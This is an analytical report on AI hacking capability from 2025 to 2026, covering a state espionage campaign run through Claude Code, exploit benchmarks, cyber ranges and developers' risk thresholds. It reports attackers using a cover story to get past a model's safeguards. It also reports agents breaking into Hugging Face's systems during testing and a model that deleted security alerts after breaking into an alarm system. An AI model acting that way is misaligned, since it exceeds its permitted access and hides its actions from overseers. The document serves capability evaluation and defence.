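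The report refers only to "Claude" and "Claude Code", without giving a model version. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 were already public by then, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released only that month, so it is a less likely candidate. The attackers were probably using one or more of the models that Anthropic had judged that year to lack catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. A handful of break-ins does not by itself contradict that judgment.

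### The missing indicators

Security researchers criticised the report almost at once. Many complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on. In a post quoted in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), he suggested that Anthropic had withheld the indicators to avoid being "called out".

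A specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack, objected that hardly any of the information could be verified because Anthropic did not identify the tools or say what the attackers had taken. The same article noted that the security firm Volexity had managed to publish indicators in October for another group it believed was using language models.

Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. This is a reasonable answer for defenders with such an agreement, but it does not help anyone else or let outsiders check the story. BleepingComputer also asked Anthropic for technical information and got no reply.

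But published indicators would have settled less than the critics implied. They might have confirmed that somebody broke into a particular company in September 2025, but they could not have shown that Claude did most of the work. Toby Lewis of Darktrace, a security company, told SecureWorld that code behaves the same inside a victim's network whether a person or an AI wrote it. Volexity had to infer that the attackers it studied used language models from indirect signs, including nonsensical decisions. The best evidence of how much of the work Claude did is in Anthropic's own logs, and an outside investigator would have to see them to test the 80–90% figure.

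Anthropic has since become more forthcoming. Its September 2026 report includes a section for indicators of compromise in a Russian espionage case and names the malware involved. Microsoft had independently published findings on some of the same methods that July. Nobody has offered comparable corroboration of the GTG-1002 campaign.

### Doubts about the model's independence

Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get what they wanted from these models 90% of the time while other people got flattery, refusals and nonsense (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025).

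This partly misreads the number, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the model did. Anthropic also said that some of that work was wrong. A model could do 90% of the work and still fail most of the time, and most of the targets do not seem to have been breached. Independent evidence also indicated that a good framework gets much more out of a model than ordinary use does. XBOW had reported a large gain on live targets in August, and CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

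Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she observed that the public still could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated, which ones standard tools could have done anyway, how often people had stepped in, or how reliable the model's output was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Klein's interviews and Graham's opening statement to Congress add some detail, but they do not provide this information.

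Anthropic's September 2026 report gives the claim some support. It describes the same way of working in every class of attacker the company had investigated since, and says publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding. In those cases, people still set the targets and reviewed the data to be taken. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, but anyone can download a public framework and see what it does, so the basic claim no longer depends entirely on the company's account.

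### Was any of it new?

Beaumont thought that the attackers had invented nothing and that existing security products would probably detect their tools. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a decades-old collection of ready-made hacking tools that is useful but has not transformed what attackers can do. Ars Technica also asked how useful the automation was if only a small number of the attacks succeeded, and whether people using traditional methods would have done better.

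Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary but concluded that, because a group could run a campaign like this with free software, others could copy it without developing anything advanced. Lewis's description of the AI seems the most accurate. He called it a "smart coordinator for standard offensive tools", which lets an operator give instructions in plain language instead of writing custom scripts. Metasploit makes individual steps easier, but a person still has to read the results and decide what to try next, and Anthropic reported that Claude did much of this work in the campaign.

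The low success rate is a fair objection to any claim that Claude was a better hacker than a person. It is a weaker objection to Klein's claim, which was about the number of people needed. Even if "a handful" means five, the group broke into one in six of its thirty targets, and a spy agency might be happy with that if it needed only a few people instead of ten. It is unknown whether ten people working without Claude would have broken into more, because Anthropic had nothing to compare the campaign with.

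### Anthropic's motives

Some critics thought the report was mainly publicity. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it "marketing guff", although he also described AI as "a super boost". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When a US senator expressed alarm about the campaign, LeCun told him he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

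Anthropic stood to gain from the report, which recommended AI for cyber defence and presented Claude as a tool for the job. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had promoted an earlier Claude model's ability to find vulnerabilities, using an example in which the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix. That is a good reason to distrust the report's more excited language, including "unprecedented" and "fundamental shift".

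Anthropic's interest is a weaker reason to think that the campaign did not happen. The company was admitting that spies had tricked its product with a simple cover story and used it to break into government agencies, and it would be odd for a company to invent that about itself. Graham testified under oath, which made lying riskier but added no independent evidence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta had published open models.

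The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why, if China was doing so well in AI, its hackers had to use Anthropic's AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would do better to build something private, because an American company was likely to notice what it was doing. She concluded that the hackers had wanted to be seen, perhaps to send a message to Washington.

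Anthropic has not explained why the group chose Claude Code. A simpler possibility than Saade's is that the tool worked well and the operators expected to avoid being caught for long enough to succeed, as they did in several cases. This became more plausible in 2026, when Anthropic reported that Russian hackers, whom it linked to a well-known state espionage group, had also run their operations through Claude despite the same risk of being caught by an American company.

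## How good did models become at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws?

The spies of 2025 mostly had Claude run common tools, and Anthropic did not claim that they used any zero-days (previously unknown flaws). By March 2026, Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 also found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

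Opus 4.6 was much worse at exploiting flaws than at finding them. When Anthropic had it try to turn the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had repeated the experiment with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times.

### Why exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it

A flaw usually lets an attacker do one small thing that the software should forbid, such as writing a few bytes to the wrong part of memory. Often the only effect is a crash. To take over the machine, the attacker has to use the flaw to control which instructions the computer runs, and software makers add defences to make this harder. For example, Linux randomises where its core code sits in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write and needs a second flaw that reveals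 the location. Browsers run each web page in a sandbox, which limits what the page can do to the rest of the computer, and escaping it usually takes another flaw.

A model that can find flaws but not exploit them mostly helps defenders, because a maintainer can fix a flaw from a good bug report, while an attacker gains little from a crash. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That gap was reassuring, but it did not last. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview results the next month, on 7 April.

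### Anthropic's tests of April 2026

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned the Firefox experiment into a benchmark. According to *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), the benchmark had 50 categories of crash, all discovered by Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview tried to exploit each one five times. The 181 working exploits therefore came from 250 runs, a success rate of 72%. In another 29 runs, the model gained control of the processor's registers, which is close to a working exploit.

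The figure of 181 is the number of successful runs, not the number of different flaws. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version of Firefox, and the test environment left out the browser's sandbox, so none of these exploits would have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Opus 4.6's two successes also came from looser, earlier testing, so the comparison doesn't show that the new model is ninety times better. But the new model succeeded most of the time and Opus 4.6 almost never did, a huge change that no plausible difference in the set-up would explain.

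Anthropic's second test covered both finding and exploiting flaws. The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that tests important software for crashes. These projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data from outside. A model gets one run at each, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it can cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to an attacker's complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

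Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Neither went higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, at least twice as many as either older model. It also caused a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5, the highest, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

Models kept getting better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. This is also some of the best outside support for Anthropic's account, because Mozilla had to fix each flaw itself.

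Carlini and colleagues attribute the jump in the model's hacking ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack. If they are right, every developer whose models get better at ordinary programming should expect a similar jump.

### How the search worked

The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, started Claude Code there, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that was essentially a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote either a bug report or a statement that it had found nothing. To keep hundreds of copies from finding the same flaw, the researchers assigned each copy a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then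 reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones.

People had to check Claude's claims in the espionage campaign, but a program could do much of the checking in these tests. The researchers mostly looked for memory errors, which standard tools detect very reliably. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. This check does not work for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because the flawed software runs without any error that a machine could detect.

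Severity is also a matter of judgment. Anthropic's contractors examined 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed with its severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this rate held for the unreviewed reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. That assumption is very uncertain because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

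Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic would not describe the others. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so it could later prove it had them at the time. The fingerprints don't reveal what the files contain, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the files could be empty.

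### What it cost

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security and often used for firewalls. Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. The best result was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine over the network, and there were several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so $20,000 is the fairer price. If "several dozen" means about forty, each finding cost around $500.

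The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. In FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of certain file servers. It did this in several hours, with no help after the first request. The flaw was unusually easy to exploit because the defences that would normally have stopped the attack did not apply to that piece of code. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6, which scored near zero when working alone, could exploit the flaw with human guidance.

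Mythos Preview could also exploit flaws that were already public. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. This matters to organisations like the hospital with the neglected server, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Carlini and colleagues say that turning a fix into an exploit has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks.

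The model also failed at some important tasks. It found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any, because Linux has several layers of defence. Its successful Linux exploits all required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not write a working exploit for it.

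Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked the model to find a way to take over a machine remotely, gone to bed, and woken to a complete exploit. Anthropic did not publish how often this worked, so this is an anecdote rather than an uplift experiment. Still, these novices seem to have gained far more than the apprentice-level skill described in the standard inability argument.

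### Why the old benchmarks stopped being useful

By April 2026 Mythos Preview was close to the maximum score on most of Anthropic's existing cyber tests, so those tests could not measure how much better the next model was. The UK government's AI Security Institute had the same problem. It estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, this was 16 minutes. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to twelve hours, on every attempt. The institute had estimated in February that the length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, but the institute could not measure the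 margin because it had no tasks that take experts more than twelve hours.

The other problem was that models might recall solutions instead of working them out. Most exploit tests use old flaws, because testers need to know that a solution exists. People have often published explanations of how to exploit these flaws, and a model may have read them during training. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on old Linux flaws, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs.

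In April, Anthropic tested on zero-days because a model cannot have memorised them. But searching for zero-days is a poor way to measure ability. Nobody knows how many flaws there are to find, so a model can't be scored out of a total, and outsiders can't repeat the test until the maintainers have fixed the flaws.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results on two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 old flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Earlier benchmarks usually gave full marks for showing that a flaw was real. ExploitBench divides the path from there to a full exploit into 16 abilities, and software checks each one. It repeats the more advanced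 checks with different memory layouts, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address that happened to work once.

On ExploitBench, most models could trigger the flaws but got no further. Mythos Preview reached the top level, where the attacker can run any code in the V8 process, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that level with the standard agent framework, though one did on two flaws with a private framework. Lee was particularly impressed by an exploit that used a plan he and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complicated.

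In ExploitGym, built by a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, models had two hours to exploit each of 898 old flaws, with some of the usual defences turned off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including runs in which the model got in through a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. The stricter count is better for measuring a specific skill, but an attacker could use any flaw that worked.

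The third benchmark, SCONE-bench, most directly addressed the possibility that models were remembering attacks from their training data. It tests whether a model can steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. Anthropic used 12 real attacks that became public only after the training data cutoffs of all the tested models. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, compared with about $20 million for the next-best Claude model. Twelve is a small sample, and a few large contracts can account for most of the money, so the number of successful attacks is a better measure than the dollar total.

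### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

ExploitBench was hard enough to be informative in May, but by September it was saturated too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded.

OpenAI thought Astra's memory of old flaws had probably inflated its score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different old V8 flaw and used that instead. On the same task, Mythos Preview had produced the exploit that impressed Lee. Knowing many old flaws is useful in real attacks, but because Astra could recall them, the 100% score is a poor guide to how it would do against software with no known flaws.

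So OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a web article that compares published scores, reports 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, which had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark. Both models did much worse on the new flaws, though memory may not be the only reason. The original score includes credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, and the newer flaws may be harder. The gap between the two models was much clearer on the new set. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, as OpenAI reported on 1 September.

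Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym and Sol scored 30.3%. Mythos Preview scored 17% (157 out of 898), but the comparison is unfair to it because OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on a later version of the benchmark with no time limit. OpenAI also kept the test environment offline, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test earlier in the summer.

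The strongest evidence came from two tests on widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, some standard research tools, and the source code of a browser and of an operating system. They let it run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel. The experts could step in for safety and to confirm results, but could not offer ideas.

Astra exploited the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web page file, the finished attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

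Mythos Preview had also contributed to a complete attack through a browser in April, but Anthropic's researchers had worked with it to extend the exploit. Astra did the equivalent with almost no help. The testers did tell Astra that its first target was not the real one, but an attacker could have done that just as easily. OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because of these two tests.

Irregular, the company that had tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 the year before, was more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date phone. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

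This appears to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The most likely explanation is that the testers counted different things as hardened and allowed different amounts of effort. When Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine for Irregular, for example, the sandbox was off, and Irregular counted only the part that had worked. The Critical definition depends heavily on the word "hardened", which the two organisations evidently use differently. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also somewhat unreliable, since both models did better on the challenges it had predicted would be hard than on those it had predicted would be medium.

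### Simulated networks

The AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges to test attacks that span many machines. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range.

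| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
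| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The two Mythos Preview rows for The Last Ones refer to the same product, tested at two stages of its training, so its success rate doubled without a new release.

Zero Energy is the AI Security Institute's hardest range. In the older ranges, the designers built in a series of weaknesses that led to the goal. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, says that this range has stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find ways in that the designers had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts would imply, with 95% confidence, that the model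 succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. However, those conditions favoured the model, because a mistake in the set-up gave it a head start and the institute had disabled the safeguards that limit the public version.

### Live defenders, stealth and closed source code

Nobody was defending the Zero Energy network either. The institute said its earlier ranges had no security staff or defensive software and did not penalize a model for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, an intruder who sets off alarms may have only minutes before somebody disconnects the machine. The earlier ranges also started with the attacker already inside the network.

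*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much active defence matters. One AI agent attacked a simulated network while others strengthened it, watched for intruders and responded. The attacker's success rate fell to between 0 and 55%, depending on the scenario. Defenders can therefore make a large difference, but they did not always stop the attacker, and few real organisations have a capable AI agent guarding their network around the clock.

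The newest models have improved least at stealth. In Irregular's tests of evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. Astra scored 100% on Irregular's tests of both vulnerability research and simulated network attacks. Weak evasion is more of a problem for spies who want to stay in a network for a long time than for criminals who want to steal files quickly.

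Most of the exploit tests also gave the model the target's source code, which attackers don't have for products such as Microsoft Windows. Lacking the source code is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and then search it for flaws. They say it found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and phone software, but they could not give details until the makers had fixed them. OpenAI tested the first of these two steps on 262 compiled programs built from private code. Astra fully worked out 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

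Programs that run only on their owner's machines, such as a bank's internal payment system, are harder to attack because the attacker has to probe the live system and risk discovery with every attempt. With other closed-source programs, an attacker can buy a copy and study it at leisure. None of these tests is a good measure of how well models can attack systems that run only on their owner's machines.

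### Weaknesses in cryptography

The flaws described so far are all mistakes in particular programs. An encryption method can also fail because the mathematics behind it is weaker than people believed. Such a weakness affects every program that uses the method, including programs with no mistakes in them, and the only remedy is to replace the method everywhere.

In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found two new cryptographic attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), pointed out that the HAWK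 result is easier to verify. Anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see that it recovers the secret keys within hours. The AES attack only makes an impractical computation somewhat faster, so experts have to check the reasoning, and even a computer-checked proof helps only if the theorem has been stated correctly.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which methods were affected or how they had found the weaknesses. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer methods that the US government has approved to withstand quantum computers.

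Outsiders cannot repeat the work as they could with HAWK, but the companies' word is not the only evidence. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had told journalists that there was a new and valid discovery about algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The US agencies described the danger slightly more cautiously than the companies did. Their statement of 2 December ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat", but not a narrow one (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

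## When and why did developers stop concluding that their models fell short?

OpenAI first dropped a claim of inability on 5 February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity without having established that it was. OpenAI had kept the previous version below High because it was not consistent enough, and the new version scored three percentage points higher on the test for consistency. The company had much stronger evidence when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, because its experts had already watched that model break into a browser and an operating system with almost no help.

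Anthropic has no equivalent date because its policy contained no formal cyber threshold in 2025. Google DeepMind had an early-warning threshold, which one of its models crossed that year.

### The warnings of November and December 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) came out on 18 November, five days after Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. OpenAI rated the model below High but expected other models to cross that threshold soon.

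The model had improved most at working on long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and hacking fills that window quickly because the tools print long logs and most approaches fail. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first OpenAI model trained to compress its earlier work and continue in a fresh window, a technique called compaction. OpenAI let it use up to ten windows. It passed six of the eight cyber range scenarios it was tested on, including four that GPT-5 had failed.

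Irregular tested the same model and saw no improvement over GPT-5. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. Irregular had the software for compaction but not enough time to experiment with it. That is the most likely reason its results differed from OpenAI's, though the two also used different challenges, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the improvement a tester measured depended on whether they knew how to use compaction.

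OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model was below High. It also recommended harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and more care to ensure that outside testers draw out a model's full ability. It suggested looking for ways a model could cause cyber harm beyond the two in the definition of High, which is sensible because that definition leaves out so much.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) cited the rise in CTF scores from 27% to 76% in three months and said the company was now planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" of cyber capability. This planning decision did not change any model's rating.

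Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the models' ability to work for long periods was the "forcing function" for the warning. He added that attacks of this kind, which depend on persistent trial and error, would be caught "pretty easily" in any defended environment. He was probably right about companies that watch their networks closely, but a hospital with a neglected server may not catch them.

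The announcement also defined High differently from the Preparedness Framework. A High model could either develop working remote zero-day exploits "against well-defended systems" or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. The first condition is stricter than the framework's, which doesn't require zero-days, and is not far from Critical. The second is looser, because it requires only help, while the framework requires automation. Under the looser wording, a model that did most of the work in a spying campaign against thirty organisations would arguably count as High. OpenAI used the framework's wording in its system cards both before and after the announcement, so the difference was probably a careless paraphrase.

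### Why GPT-5.2-Codex stayed below High

Eight days after the warning, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex and again concluded that the model fell short of High. It had the best score so far on professional-level CTF puzzles, but it was inconsistent. OpenAI wrote that a pattern of mistakes, "even occasional ones", was incompatible with cyber operations at the scale that High describes.

GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 11 cyber range scenarios, one fewer than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It passed one of the eight by a route the designers had not intended.

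Unreliability matters less when attempts are cheap. Irregular found that GPT-5.2-Codex cost an average of $5.90 per success in vulnerability research and $32.80 per success in simulated network attacks, including the cost of failed runs. Consistency still matters, mainly because failed attempts can alert a defender.

### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm through either of the two routes in its definition of High, and found that all of them had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test and set a score on each test, called a canary threshold, that would indicate possible High capability.

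| Skill | Test | From GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level CTF puzzles | No material change |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | 87% to 90% |
| Attacking from start to finish | Cyber Range, 15 simulated networks | 53% to 80% |

On the CTF puzzles and the cyber ranges, OpenAI gave the model sixteen attempts at each task and gave credit for occasional success. One success was enough to pass a range scenario. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI instead measured how often the model succeeded on a single attempt, averaged over three tries. The model had a general description of its goal but no source code, so it had to probe each application from outside. OpenAI's experts considered the flaws in these applications fairly straightforward, so the benchmark tested whether the model could find them reliably.

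GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three thresholds, which OpenAI called "necessary but not sufficient" for High. If severe harm requires all three skills, failing any one test is enough to rule out High, which is how OpenAI had cleared its earlier models.

Passing is weaker evidence than failing because the tests are easier than real attacks. The CTF puzzles test isolated skills along scripted paths. CVE-Bench covers only flaws in web applications, which OpenAI considers less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. The ranges have no defenders and little of the clutter of a network in daily use, which makes the right path easier to find. So OpenAI lost its usual evidence that the model was incapable, but the passing results did not prove that it could carry out real attacks.

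This reasoning is sound if all three skills are necessary, but they may not be, because a person can supply a skill that the model lacks. The operators of the espionage campaign did so by checking Claude's claims at important moments, and a model as inconsistent as GPT-5.2-Codex might have been adequate for them. OpenAI could fairly reply that High is defined by automation, so a model that needs a supervisor doesn't meet it, but a model can fall short of that definition and still be unsafe.

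### A three-point difference

OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts. A score of 87% is about 89 successes and a score of 90% is about 92, so the two models differed by roughly three successes. OpenAI had said that the older model's score was below the threshold and the newer model's was not, so the threshold must lie between the two scores.

If both models had the same chance of success on every attempt, a difference of three points or more would turn up by luck about half the time. The real figure is probably lower, since some challenges are so easy that a model always solves them, but the difference is still too small to show that either model was more consistent. OpenAI described the two as "performing comparably". A model that fails one attempt in ten still makes the occasional mistakes that OpenAI said in December were incompatible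 with High.

The cyber ranges are better evidence that something had changed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, although GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already solved two of them. The other three were new:

- In one, the model had to realise that a server was running a modified program, find a copy, work out its weakness and use it. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them part of the answer.
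- Another required it to keep control of a machine through a connection that kept failing, which takes more patience than ingenuity.
- The third involved a flaw from 2025 that the designers had expected the model to look up online. OpenAI ran the scenario without web access, and the model found the flaw anyway.

The model also got into places it was not supposed to reach. In a scenario about evading detection, it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The model failed after OpenAI closed this hole, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. Real networks also have unintended holes, so the 80% pass rate may understate what the model could do.

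However, one success in sixteen is a low threshold. The next model, GPT-5.4, scored only 73% on the same scenarios, but nobody concluded that OpenAI's models had become worse at hacking.

The February decision may still have been right. Models improve in small steps, so some small step has to cross any line a company draws. Wrongly treating a model as High mostly inconveniences customers, while the opposite mistake could be a disaster. But the date reflects where OpenAI had put the line more than when its models became dangerous. GPT-5.2-Codex was nearly as good on two of the three tests, and it had already been on the market for seven weeks.

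### Irregular's results

Irregular tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and reran its challenges on two older models for comparison. These were its average success rates on short tasks that each test one skill:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
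| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released without treating it as High, matched or beat the new model on all three. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* described the new model as "materially similar" to the two older ones.

The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding software and the older models in its own agent framework. The new model sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 79% on network attacks in Irregular's December tests but eleven points lower in the rerun, so changing the set-up or the choice of challenges can shift these scores by more than most of the differences between the models.

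Irregular's other result, from its CyScenarioBench, is harder to discount. The benchmark consists of longer attacks in which the model has to plan several stages, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. Neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor GPT-5.2-Codex completed any of them. GPT-5.3-Codex often found a plausible way in, but then it lost track of what it was doing or kept relying on an early assumption that had turned out to be false.

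This is good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target. It does not rule out a High rating, because a model can also qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which requires less planning. Irregular thought the model eased bottlenecks in this work when the task was clearly defined. It called the High rating conservative, and OpenAI had said much the same.

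However, OpenAI wrote in the same card that the risk is "best assessed in terms of operations or campaigns", and CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test, looks more like a campaign than any of the three canary tests. Anyone who gives that test the most weight would conclude that the model was probably not High.

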